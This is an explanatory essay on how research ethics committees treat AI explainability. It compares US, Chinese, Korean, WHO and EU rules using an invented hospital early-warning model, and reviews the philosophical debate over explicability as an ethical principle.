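# Explainability as a principle in the ethics review of AI research

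## What does ethics review examine, and what does "explainable" mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable if someone can give a person an understandable and accurate account of why it produced a result. Many statements of AI ethics include explainability, either as its own principle or as part of transparency. Ethics committees, which review research plans before work starts, now have to consider it too. When a plan involves testing an AI system on people, the committee may have to ask whether the researchers disclose enough about how the system works and whether the explanations that come with its results are accurate. Most of the detailed cases come from medicine, but universities and companies that study other kinds of AI face the same questions.

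### What a committee reviews and decides

An ethics committee is also called a research ethics committee or, in the United States, an institutional review board (IRB). Researchers send it a protocol, the written plan of their study. International standards such as the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles for medical research, call for independent review of research on human beings. Most countries have put those standards into law or regulation, according to *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) report on how ethics review deals with AI.

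Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB review of research* (2020), a committee may approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. The committee must notify the researchers in writing, and if it disapproves the study, it must state its reasons and let them respond. Hospital or university officials cannot approve a study that the committee has disapproved. After approval, the committee may observe the research, and it may suspend or end a study that departs from its requirements or leads to unexpected serious harm. When the full committee meets, a majority of members must be present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. This requirement matters for explainability because not everyone who votes on a study will understand an account of an AI system that only a statistician can follow.

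The criteria for approval are also fairly well settled. The first in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) is that researchers must minimise risk by using procedures consistent with sound research design. Scientific validity is therefore part of ethics review, because a study that cannot answer its own question exposes people to risk needlessly. The remaining risk must be reasonable in relation to the benefits that participants can expect and the importance of the knowledge. Selection of participants must be equitable, and they, or someone legally authorised to act for them, must give informed consent unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, the plan must also provide for safety monitoring and privacy. Explainability is not one of the criteria, so a committee that cares about it has to show how it affects risk, consent or another item on the list. A US committee also may not count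 the long-range effects of applying the new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. It can therefore consider how an AI system that nobody can follow affects the people in a particular study, but not whether hospitals in general ought to rely on such systems.

Not all AI research goes to an ethics committee. WHO holds that AI health tools need committee review when researchers test them with human participants, whether the tools are meant for direct use on people or to influence human behaviour. However, a company that tests an algorithm on its own users may class the work as product improvement and never submit it for review.

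An ethics committee can also review a study without examining the AI system itself. WHO describes a study in which researchers planned to record 25 adolescents in treatment for depression and related disorders, so that a company's software could look for signs of illness in their voices. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who would have access to the recordings and what the company could do with the results. WHO suggests several questions the committee could also have asked, including what evidence supported the hypothesis, whether 25 people were enough, and whether the adolescents understood how the tool was designed and how it could diagnose depression.

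### A protocol for a hospital ward

In an invented example, a hospital submits a protocol to an ethics committee to test a model that warns staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level and blood test results, along with the labels that the equipment attaches to these data, such as the time of the reading and the make of the monitor. It produces a new risk score every hour. If the score passes a threshold, a warning appears on the nurses' screen with three reasons beneath it, such as a rising breathing rate. Staff decide what to do and may dismiss the warning.

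A company built the model from the records of other hospitals. The model is a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow its calculation, both because the company keeps the code secret and because the calculation involves millions of numbers. In the protocol, the researchers report how often the model was right on the company's own data. They describe the system as explainable because it shows reasons, but they offer no evidence that the reasons are correct.

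The closest real case in the WHO report is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A large vendor of electronic health records developed the model and tested it on its own patient records, and many US health systems used it. Independent researchers later found that it missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it sent alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company contested the finding but later released a new version with different data variables and a different definition of when sepsis begins. The researchers found the problem by comparing alerts with what happened to patients, which does not require knowing why the model raised a given alert. This suggests that the committee reviewing the ward protocol should ask for external validation, a test on data from places or times other than those the model was built on, whatever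 it decides about the three reasons on the screen.

### How authors use the words

Ethics committees will find little help in the literature with defining their terms. Vainio-Pekka, Agbese and colleagues (2023) mapped 142 studies in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Research Field of AI Ethics* and noted that research on explainable AI still lacks agreed definitions of its core concepts. The meaning of "transparency" varies by discipline. In parts of computer science it has even meant that a process is invisible to the user, which is close to the opposite of what an ethics committee wants.

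Authors can define transparency very differently. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines it as a state of affairs in which an audience can obtain information that is relevant, understandable and sufficient for a given purpose. Transparency is therefore always of something, for someone and to some end. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020), a report for the health policy charity PHG Foundation, adopts a much less demanding definition from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, which requires only that somebody disclose information of a specified type, whether or not the audience can use it.

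Suppose the company behind the ward model sends the committee its entire code. The company has been transparent by O'Neill's standard but not by that of Hayes and colleagues, at least towards a committee with no programmers on it. Both sides want information that people can use, so the dispute is partly about what to call "transparency". It still causes trouble in practice, because a researcher can promise transparency and mean only disclosure, while the committee expects information it can use. The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose scheme Ordish and colleagues summarise, uses the word differently again, as a heading for traceability, explainability and communication.

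The thin sense is more useful for reading protocols because it separates transparency from explainability, and either can fail without the other. Transparency means disclosing what a system is for, what data and methods its makers used, how it operates and what its known risks are. Explainability concerns the account of a result. An interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, can provide both. For example, a rule might give two points for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure, and alert a doctor at five. Anyone who has the rule and the readings can see why it sent the alert. (Some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, so the committee should check which is meant.) A black-box model needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the result.

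The reason a model is opaque affects what a committee can usefully demand. Hayes and colleagues distinguish opacity caused by secrecy, by the reader's lack of technical skill, and by the complexity of the calculation. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or plainer language partly makes up for missing skill, but neither does much about a calculation that even experts may not understand. The ward model has all three problems, so even if the company published everything, the nurses would be no closer to knowing why the patient in bed 12 had set off a warning.

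### Four things that look alike

A reviewer who reads that a system is "accurate, transparent and explainable" can easily confuse four separate things: an accurate result, a disclosed algorithm, a faithful explanation and a plausible explanation. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model did, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a person. Each of the four can occur without the other three, as some variations on the ward study show.

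A model can give an accurate result without any explanation. For example, a model warns that a patient will deteriorate, and she does that night. The company discloses nothing about the algorithm, and this version of the screen shows no reasons, so nobody outside the company can say anything about how the model produced the warning.

Suppose a company discloses only its algorithm, publishing the code, the training method and every number in the model. The model then gives a low score to a man who goes into intensive care six hours later. Engineers can rerun the calculation and get the same score, but they cannot say why it was low.

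*A faithful explanation alone.* The algorithm is secret again, and the model raises a false alarm about a patient who is recovering well. The explanation given is the make of the bedside monitor. The nurse finds this absurd, but it describes the model's behaviour exactly. At one of the hospitals that supplied the training records, the sickest patients were on monitors of that make, so the model learned to treat the make as a sign of danger.

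*A plausible explanation alone.* The same secret model raises the same false alarm, but with a different explanation method. The screen now shows a slightly raised breathing rate and a falling blood pressure. Both readings are real, and either would worry a nurse, but neither noticeably affected the score, which still came from the make of the monitor.

The last two cases differ only in the text under the warning. The foolish-sounding text would let the hospital find the fault, which the sensible-sounding text hides. The sensible-sounding text may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement should have caught an error, because it gives two good clinical reasons to a nurse who would have doubted an alarm alone. Ordish and colleagues report a related point from the philosopher Peter Lipton, that an explanation can be good as an explanation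 even though its premises are false. People judge whether an explanation is coherent, which they can do without access to the model.

The four also require different evidence. Researchers check accuracy by comparing warnings with what happened to patients. Disclosure can be checked by reading documents, and plausibility by asking nurses. Faithfulness is harder to check because it requires comparing the explanation with the workings of a model that nobody can follow, and nurses' opinions can't replace that comparison. In the ward protocol, the researchers supply some evidence of accuracy, from the company's own data, and none of faithfulness. When they call the system "explainable", the committee learns only that text will appear on a screen.

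### Explaining what, and to whom

Ordish and colleagues advise anyone who wants an explanation to say exactly what needs explaining. For a machine learning model, that may be the whole model or a single output. An account of the whole ward model would cover which readings it generally relies on, which patients it does badly on, and what happens to its scores when a blood test is missing. An account of one result would say why the patient in bed 12 got a warning at three in the morning. Neither account can replace the other, because the model may rely mostly on breathing rate across thousands of patients but have flagged this one because of a blood test.

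The hospital promises reasons for each warning, so it is offering to explain only some of the model's individual results. If the model gives no warning about a patient who then collapses, staff get no reasons either. Judging by the sepsis system, these missed cases may matter most. It missed two thirds of cases, and staff would have learned nothing about them from even a perfectly faithful explanation of every alert it sent. A committee that wants to know about missed patients has to ask for an explanation of the model as a whole.

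The right explanation depends as much on who is asking as on what they ask about. The company's developers need an explanation to find and repair faults, so it can be technical, and they would want it to include details such as the make of the monitor. Lipton observes that children answer every "because" with another "why", and developers should do the same. If a developer learns that breathing rate raised the score, they should ask why the model gives breathing rate so much weight. A nurse on a night shift can usually stop at the first answer. She needs a short explanation that helps her decide whether to go to the patient now or finish what she is doing.

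The committee must judge whether the risks are reasonable before any warning has appeared on the ward, so it mostly needs information about the whole model and how the researchers tested its explanations. Sample screens with well-chosen explanations are weak evidence because they show at most that the explanations can sound right.

A patient deciding whether to take part would want to know that software will score her every hour, what data it uses, how often it is wrong, and that staff remain in charge of her care. This mostly calls for disclosure in plain language, and WHO thought the committee in the voice study could have asked about roughly the same things on the adolescents' behalf. The reasons for a particular warning are of little use to the patient at that stage, but they become important later if a warning changes her treatment and she asks why. The nurse can then pass on only what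 the screen showed, and if that explanation was plausible but wrong, the nurse will unknowingly give the patient a wrong answer.

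## What do the rules for ethics review require?

Unlike the US rules, China's now explicitly require ethics committees to consider explainability. In spring 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments issued trial Measures for the ethics review of AI research and development. Under these Measures a committee examines six matters, including transparency and explainability.

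The departments adopted the Measures on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* (2026), and the ministry announced them on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) is an unofficial English translation of the whole text. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, translates the draft that the ministry published for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 CSET was still translating the final version. Xinhua's brief official report in English, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), names well-being, fairness and controllability as the focus of review but does not mention explainability, which is also on the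 list.

### What researchers submit and how a committee decides

The Measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies whose AI work in China may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The work need not involve human participants, so a company could need approval to build a model that sways public opinion.

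Each organisation must set up its own ethics committee, with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If it has no committee, or its committee cannot review projects adequately, it must commission a "service centre", an outside body that reviews AI projects for other organisations.

Article 12 lists what the person in charge of a project submits. The main document is a plan that covers the project's background and aims, the people and institutions involved, and the source of funding. The plan must also describe the algorithm's mechanisms and principles, where the data come from, how the researchers will test the system, what they expect to produce, and where and for whom they expect it to be useful. The person in charge also submits an assessment of the ethical risks, arrangements for monitoring and dealing with them, and a written promise to respect research ethics and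 integrity.

The hospital in the ward example could easily supply most of this. The algorithm is harder, since the company keeps its code secret. But Article 12 does not mention code, and a few pages on how the model learned from past records to turn readings into a risk score might be enough. If the committee wants more, the company can show it things it would not publish, because China's general rules on ethics review forbid committee members to disclose, without permission, technical secrets they learn during a review. Those rules, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), took effect in December 2023 and still apply to anything the AI Measures do not cover.

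A meeting needs at least five members, and under the 2023 rules two thirds of those present must agree on the decision. The committee has 30 days to decide after accepting the application, or longer if the case is complex or the papers need correcting. It can approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it. The Chinese wording for sending it back means that the committee reviews the project again after the changes, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the Measures, describes it the same way. Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", which makes it sound like a formality. A committee with doubts about the three reasons on the nurses' screen can use this option to ask for evidence and examine it before the study starts. Researchers who disagree with a decision have three working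 days to appeal, and if their grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven.

After approval, researchers must report any change in the ethical risks. The committee reviews the project again, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

Two committee members can review some projects without a full meeting. This simplified procedure covers projects with no more than everyday risk, follow-up reviews when little has changed, and minor changes that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit. An important change to an explanation could be approved this way. If the company replaced the method that picks the three reasons, the nurses would see different reasons, but the hospital could honestly call the change minor because the risk scores would stay the same. The case must go to the general procedure if the reviewers have doubts or disagree, but that may not happen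 unless one of them asks how the change affects the explanations.

In a public emergency, committees should generally finish their review within 72 hours, which leaves little time to test anything the researchers have not already tested.

### Which projects get a second review

Some projects need expert re-examination after the organisation's own committee has passed them. The list currently covers the development of three kinds of system:

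- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise people or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

Local government or the responsible ministry assembles the experts, who report within 30 days. The committee then makes its decision in light of their opinion. These projects generally have follow-up reviews at least every six months. Developers may skip re-examination if China's rules on, for example, generative AI already require their work to be registered or approved, and ethical compliance is a condition of that registration or approval. The ministry presents this exception as a way to spare companies extra work.

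The ward model probably falls outside the list because it only issues warnings and staff decide what to do. It would be much harder to exclude a version that ordered transfers to intensive care by itself, although the Measures do not define "highly autonomous". Even if that version were on the list, nobody would necessarily examine its explanations more closely. Under the 2023 rules, the experts check whether the committee's opinion followed the law and was reasonable. They can question the researchers, but they do not have to test the system.

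### The explainability criterion

Article 15 sets out what committees should focus on. In shortened form, they ask:

1. Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable given its benefits?
2. Is the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and have the developers acted against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms?
3. Will the system cope with unusual conditions, can users control it and intervene, and are there plans for monitoring and emergencies?
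4. Have the developers reasonably disclosed its purpose, operating logic, ways of interacting and potential risks, and have they used effective technical means to make it more explainable?
5. Do logs record enough about the data and the system to trace what happened, and are the staff qualified?
6. Does the project adequately protect private data?

The first half of the fourth question is about transparency. A committee can easily see whether the researchers have provided something on purpose, interaction and risks. "Operating logic" is vaguer. "The model combines vital signs and blood results into an hourly score" and a fifty-page technical paper both describe the logic of the ward model. The word "reasonably" lets the committee choose a level of detail between the two, but the Measures give no guidance on which level to choose and do not specify who should receive the information. Hayes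 and colleagues hold that transparency always has an audience, so on their view a committee would have to decide who the audience is before it could judge whether the disclosure was sufficient.

The second half requires developers to make the system more explainable, but the Measures set no threshold and no baseline for comparison. A black box that shows three reasons on the screen is arguably more explainable than one that shows none. The Chinese text refers to the explainability of "algorithms, models and systems" and does not mention individual results. A developer might therefore meet the requirement by describing how the model behaves in general, which would not help a nurse understand a particular warning.

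The Measures also do not require anyone to check whether the reasons given in an explanation match what the model did. In the earlier example, the ward screen listed a raised breathing rate as the reason for an alarm that the make of the monitor had caused. The hospital could still submit that screen as its technical means.

A committee that wants to be stricter has its strongest basis in the word "effective". A method that gives the wrong reasons does not make a system more explainable in any useful sense, so the committee could insist on evidence that the reasons are faithful. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the word adds almost nothing. But a developer could reply that "effective" only means using a recognised technique, and neither the text nor the ministry's official explanation rules that out.

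The Measures also leave unclear how much the criterion counts. Committees must consider it, but they don't have to refuse a project that does badly on it. They could find the ward model poorly explained and approve it anyway because the likely benefits are large. The penalties in the 2023 rules don't clarify this either, since they cover violations such as forging review documents, starting without approval and going beyond what the committee approved. The hospital would be falsifying documents if it invented a test of its explanations, but no specific penalty would apply if it said it had never run one.

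Leaving the standard open is defensible because the Measures cover everything from medical software to systems that influence public opinion, and a single threshold would suit few of them. But committees will set different standards, and lenient ones can spread because the Measures allow organisations working on a project together to recognise each other's reviews. A hospital with a demanding committee could end up relying on an approval from a company whose committee only checked that explanations would appear.

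Technical standards could reduce that variation. Article 4 calls for national and industry standards on AI ethics but does not supply any. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists "turning review experience into technical standards" among its tasks. So the ministry still expected then that the standards would come from the work of the committees that need them.

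### How the Chinese wording developed

The general rules of 2023 do not mention explainability. They require algorithms to be designed, built and applied in line with fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability. They also require consent forms to be complete, state the risks objectively and be easy to understand. These consent requirements still matter for AI research on people, because the 2026 Measures do not deal with consent separately. In the ward study, the committee would rely on the 2023 rules to ask what patients learn about the software that scores them.

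Explainability entered the rules with the 2025 draft, in nearly its present form. The draft had five points of review and no separate one for privacy. The ministry changed one word that directly affects explainability, replacing the draft's call for "timely" disclosure with a call for reasonable disclosure. "Timely" concerns when developers disclose something, while "reasonably" also applies to how much they disclose. A company that wants to keep its methods secret will probably prefer the new word, although a committee can also use it to call a thin description unreasonable. The ministry's explanation does not discuss the change.

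The final version also narrows the risks that researchers must assess. The draft covered risks from the technology's intended use, misuse and abuse, while the final version refers only to risks from its expected application. Committees can still raise automation bias, since a nurse's overreliance on a convincing explanation is arguably part of the expected application, but this would have been easier under the draft.

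### Medical guidance from China and South Korea

The most detailed Chinese guidance on explanation concerns medical imaging. In August 2026, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, a set of ethical guidelines for research on AI that reads scans, written by a medical subcommittee of China's national science ethics commission. The guidelines define explainability as a feature of a system that enables a specific human audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. This is an improvement on the Measures, which don't specify an audience.

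For black-box models, the guidelines call for an account of explainability, so that doctors and regulators can "understand and trust" the model's diagnoses. Trust is a risky goal, because people can trust a plausible explanation that is not faithful to how the model works. The general principles are better, because they call for the system's logic and decision-making to be verifiable as well as understandable. That comes close to requiring faithful explanations, but the guidelines do not describe how to verify them.

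The guidelines are much more specific about how to test results. Researchers should repeat their tests on different equipment, in different hospitals and on different groups of patients, and should carry out external validation and prospective clinical trials. The guidelines also include measures of performance, such as sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the algorithm correctly identifies. They contain no similar tests or measures for explanations. The part on ethics review has an item headed "transparent and explainable, responsibility traceable", but it mostly directs the committee to research records, performance on different equipment and arrangements for tracing problems, so a committee could complete the item without examining any explanations.

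A 2025 Chinese paper on reviewing medical AI research, *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析*, has similar priorities. Algorithmic transparency is one of its two themes, but its recommendations for review focus mainly on consent and the balance of risk and benefit.

*Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes guidelines that South Korea's National Institutes of Health published in August 2023. One of their six principles is "transparency, explainability, and reliability". The framework divides research into six stages, from a preliminary ethics review to monitoring after a system is in use, and gives a checklist for each.

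The framework lists the institutional review board as a reviewer at the third stage, when researchers develop the model. The questions at that stage cover the people whose data the researchers use, how they divide and clean the data, privacy and bias. "Are the results interpretable?" appears only at the fifth stage, when the system goes into use, and the reviewers listed there are the researchers, the developers and the government. The fourth stage includes a related question, whether researchers can analyse or trace unexpected results, but it does not list the board either. If a hospital followed the framework literally, the board would finish its listed review before anyone asked whether the results made sense to a person.

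The question "Are the results interpretable?" is also easy to answer with a simple yes. The ward researchers could do so by pointing to their three reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the framework relies on self-regulation, does not divide responsibilities clearly and had not yet been tried in practice.

A committee might want the principle to have two parts: a transparent algorithm and an accurate explanation of its results. The Chinese texts include some form of the first part, and the imaging guidelines come close to the second when they call for verification. None of these documents adopts the full definition, and neither does the Korean framework.

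### International and non-medical guidance

The Korean principles come from WHO's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. In its principle of "transparency, explainability and intelligibility", intelligibility means that developers, users and regulators can understand the technology, and transparency and explainability are the two ways to achieve this. Developers should publish or document enough information before they design or deploy a system, including its assumptions, its limits and the nature of its data. They should also make the system as explainable as possible, in a way that suits whoever receives the explanation.

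The qualification "as far as possible" matters because, if nobody can explain a complex model well, its developers can say they have gone as far as they could. The 2021 guidance acknowledges that explainability may reduce accuracy, and it calls for rigorous testing of algorithms in the settings where people will use them. This testing would show whether the system works, but not that the reasons on the ward screen were false. WHO was more doubtful about relying on explainability in its 2026 report on ethics review.

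Other bodies place explainability under different headings. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 guidelines on AI in biomedical research and healthcare cover it under trustworthiness, one of their ten principles. The UK Statistics Authority's guidance on machine learning, which applies to research and statistics of all kinds, treats transparency and explainability together as one of its main ethical considerations. A university committee could use this guidance to review a study that medical guidelines would not fit, such as one that predicts which households will fall into debt.

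### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI products and their use. It may apply to a study alongside the rules on ethics review, but much research is exempt. One exemption covers systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The ward study would probably qualify for neither exemption if the company meant to sell the model, since the hospital would be testing it on real patients.

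Article 13 concerns high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and AI used in areas such as hiring and education. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Unlike China's fourth criterion, Article 13 specifies who the explanation is for, which in the ward study would be the hospital.

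Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk systems has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to a list of uses that includes hiring and credit but not medical devices in general, so a patient on a hospital ward might well not have it. The organisation that made the decision must give the explanation, and an employer could describe the system's role correctly without knowing why the system gave an applicant a low score.

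Neither article includes a test of whether an explanation matches what the model did. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but that requirement concerns their results rather than their explanations. One can argue that a false explanation is not "meaningful", and a court may eventually agree. A similar argument can be made about "effective" in the Chinese Measures.

Committees also need to check when the duties apply. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A researcher who cites Article 13 in a protocol today is therefore citing a duty that does not yet apply.

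### The rules compared

| Text | Who is bound | What developers or researchers must disclose | Is the accuracy of explanations tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, general measures (2023) | Organisations whose science or technology work needs ethics review | No specific list for AI; algorithms must respect transparency | No; explainability does not appear |
| China, AI Measures (2026) | Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies whose AI work poses ethical risks | Purpose, operating logic, ways of interacting and risks; the application also covers the algorithm's mechanisms, data and testing | No test set; technical means must be "effective" |
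| China, medical imaging guidelines (2026) | Guidance for researchers on AI imaging | An account of black-box models for doctors and regulators | Logic should be verifiable, but with no method given |
| South Korea, healthcare AI guidelines (2023) | Healthcare AI researchers, through self-regulation | A short public description of the development plan | No; the checklist asks whether results are interpretable |
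| WHO guidance (2021) | Nobody by law; guidance for governments, developers and health services | Assumptions, limits, data and development of the model | No; it calls for testing of the algorithm |
| EU AI Act (2024, with later dates for high-risk duties) | Providers and users of high-risk systems; much research is exempt | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, risks and interpreting the output; in some cases an explanation to the person affected | No test set; explanations to those affected must be "clear and meaningful" |

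## Is explainability an ethical requirement in its own right?

China's Measures make explainability a point of review in itself, while a US committee can consider it only as part of another issue, such as risk or consent. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right, and the disagreement matters most when an explanation would not benefit the people in a study. In that case, a committee can ignore explainability if it is only a means to other ends, but if it is an ethical requirement in its own right, its absence counts against the study however good the model's results are.

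Another, more practical dispute is whether researchers and doctors may use a system that nobody can explain. Many who would allow it compare AI to medicines, which doctors prescribe if trials show they work, even when nobody knows how.

### The case for a fifth principle

Medical ethicists often reason from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy (people's ability to make their own decisions) and justice (a fair distribution of benefits and harms). In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues examined six declarations on AI ethics, which contained 47 principles in total. They concluded that these could be condensed into five: the four from medicine and a new one they called "explicability".

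Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, describes the two parts of the new principle. Intelligibility answers "how does it work?", and accountability answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" Explicability is therefore broader than explainability. In the ward study, the hospital could name the company as responsible for the model and a senior doctor as responsible for how staff respond to warnings. That would provide some accountability without explaining how the model works.

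Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, quote the main argument for the principle. In outline, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers and users of AI should do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly.
2. They can do good and avoid harm only if they understand the good and harm that the AI is doing.
3. They can respect autonomy only if people who hand a decision to AI know how it would act in their place.
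4. They can act justly only if someone is accountable for bad outcomes, which requires some understanding of why those outcomes arose.
5. So AI should be explicable.

Most of this does not require understanding how a model works internally. The sepsis system's faults showed up in its results, and a hospital can learn how a model would act in a doctor's place by running it on thousands of past cases. Only the premise about justice concerns why something happened. Suppose a patient dies after the model gave her a low score. The company may be to blame for its choice of training records, the hospital for connecting the model badly, or the staff for trusting it, and nobody can tell which without finding out what went wrong.

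Adams gives an example in which understanding also matters for avoiding harm. The example is a hypothetical use of a much-discussed model that Caruana and colleagues revisited. A hospital doctor has to decide which patients with pneumonia to admit, and the model estimates each patient's risk of dying. In the past records used to train the model, patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The model therefore learned that asthma lowers the risk, and a doctor who relied on it would send patients with asthma home.

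Anyone who knows a little about lungs could recognise the asthma fault once they saw it. The model's original developers were more worried that it might contain other faults nobody had noticed. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not reveal the asthma fault, because its predictions for patients with asthma were correct. Measuring outcomes after the hospital started using the model probably would reveal it, but only after patients had been harmed. An ethics committee has to decide before then, so it has more reason than most to want to understand the model.

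Floridi's premises therefore support explicability as a useful and sometimes necessary means, but they don't yet show that it belongs alongside the other four principles. Good record-keeping is also necessary for finding out who caused a bad outcome, but nobody proposes it as a principle of ethics.

### Can a means be a principle?

Cortese and colleagues think that the argument undermines its own conclusion. They adopt Beauchamp and Childress's definition of a moral principle as a general norm for guiding and evaluating conduct. In Floridi's account, people need explicability to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. Cortese and colleagues argue that if explicability always comes together with those aims, its value depends on them, so it is not a principle in itself. They call it an "epistemic requirement", meaning something people have to know before they can apply the real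 principles, and a demand that follows from those principles. They still consider it important, and they extend their conclusion to all kinds of AI.

Ursin and colleagues had already reached a similar view about AI in radiology by showing how each principle leads to a demand for explanation. Adams summarises their reasoning. Beneficence and non-maleficence require doctors to explain their thinking and encourage developers to build systems that people can oversee. Autonomy requires an honest exchange that lets patients understand their situation and how it was assessed. Justice requires that patients can understand and appeal against decisions about their care.

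This position would be wrong if someone were owed an explanation that served none of the four principles. Suppose a bank's black-box model refuses a woman a loan that she could never have repaid. The refusal is correct and probably spares her harm, and she does not want to appeal or apply elsewhere. Many people would still think the bank owes her a reason. Cortese and colleagues could answer that withholding a reason is disrespectful or unfair, which brings the case back under autonomy or justice. That may be right, but the four principles are so broad that a similar answer could be given in almost any case, which makes the position hard to refute. It also gives a committee little help in deciding how much weight an explanation should have against other considerations.

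Adams argues that explicability can be a principle even though it serves the other four. In his view, Beauchamp and Childress originally justified their principles by their role in connecting general moral theory with the practical requirements of medicine. Explicability qualifies by this standard because it connects the demands of moral theory with technical demands in AI, such as the ability to find out how a model works. Adams compares it with a "mutuality principle" that others have proposed in bioethics.

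The historical part of this defence is open to dispute. Beauchamp has written that he and Childress use the word "principles" for the most general standards of conduct, which favours the critics. Adams replies that their views have changed over time and that other followers of their approach see principles differently. More seriously, his test seems easy to pass. Informed consent and confidentiality also connect moral theory with medical practice, so it isn't clear why they should not become principles too. Floridi and Cowls wanted a short list because AI ethics already had too many principles. But Loi and colleagues, who accept that the four principles need additions, have proposed three more instead of one: control, transparency and accountability.

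Cortese and colleagues also report Robbins's objection that a general principle of explainability is misdirected because low-risk uses of AI do not need it. They doubt that low-risk uses are easy to identify. They also point out that explainability concerns the explanations people can provide if asked. A company, for example, does not have to justify every decision it makes, but it should be able to do so in court. If the principle is understood this way, it is much less demanding than critics such as Robbins suggest, because nobody has to explain every result of a harmless system.

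The disagreement narrows further when people turn the principle into guidance. The European Commission's expert group adopted explicability as one of its four principles in 2019, but accepted that a black-box model's result cannot always be explained. In those cases, it said, other measures may be needed instead, such as auditing and clear communication about what the system can do. The group held that how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who thinks explainability is only a means to other ends could accept nearly all of this.

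### The comparison with medicines

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for using black-box models in 2019. According to Freyer et al. (2024), who reviewed the academic debate, he introduced what ethicists now call the double standard argument. Its steps are:

1. Doctors may use a medicine that nobody fully understands if there is good evidence that it works.
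2. There can be equally good evidence that a black-box model works.
3. No relevant difference between medicines and models justifies a stricter standard for models.
4. So doctors may use a black-box model without an explanation of how it works.

London and others who take this view, such as McCoy and colleagues, want evidence of how a system performs in clinical use. Ploug and Holm use the same comparison but also want systems to be "contestable", meaning that people have enough information about a system's data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision to challenge its recommendations.

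The comparison depends heavily on what counts as good evidence. In a drug trial, researchers compare patients who received the medicine with similar patients who did not. Few AI systems have gone through a comparable trial. WHO cites a count of only 65 randomised trials of AI in medical settings published between 2020 and 2022. Developers more often test a model on old records, and the pneumonia model would have done well on such a test.

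Even a correct prediction may not help patients. WHO describes a randomised trial in which a model predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but patients were no less likely to die and left hospital no sooner. If "works" means patients do better, as it does for medicines, that model did not work. None of this refutes London's argument, but it makes his condition much harder to meet than a requirement that the model be accurate.

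The ward model doesn't meet it yet, since the only evidence comes from the company's own data. The hospital could fairly reply that it wants to run the study to get better evidence. The right comparison for a research committee is therefore with an experimental medicine. Researchers may give one to people before anyone knows exactly how it works, but they first need reasonable evidence from earlier tests that it is safe to try. For a model, the nearest equivalent to those tests is external validation. London's argument gives the hospital good grounds to study a black-box model, provided it has done this validation, but weaker grounds to rely on one.

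Critics also object that medicines are more stable than models. A tablet made next year should contain the same substance as those in the trial, but even an unchanged model may by then be running on very different data, because the hospital has bought new monitors or doctors have changed how they treat a disease. WHO warns that AI developed for one population may not suit another, and that AI research can lead to a commercial product within 12 months, whereas a medicine can take a decade or longer. A company can also change the model itself, as the maker of the sepsis system did, and evidence about the old version may then be of little use in judging the new one.

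Some papers that Freyer et al. reviewed add that evidence about AI is more likely to be confounded than evidence about medicines, meaning that some other factor produced the pattern. In the pneumonia records, that factor was aggressive treatment.

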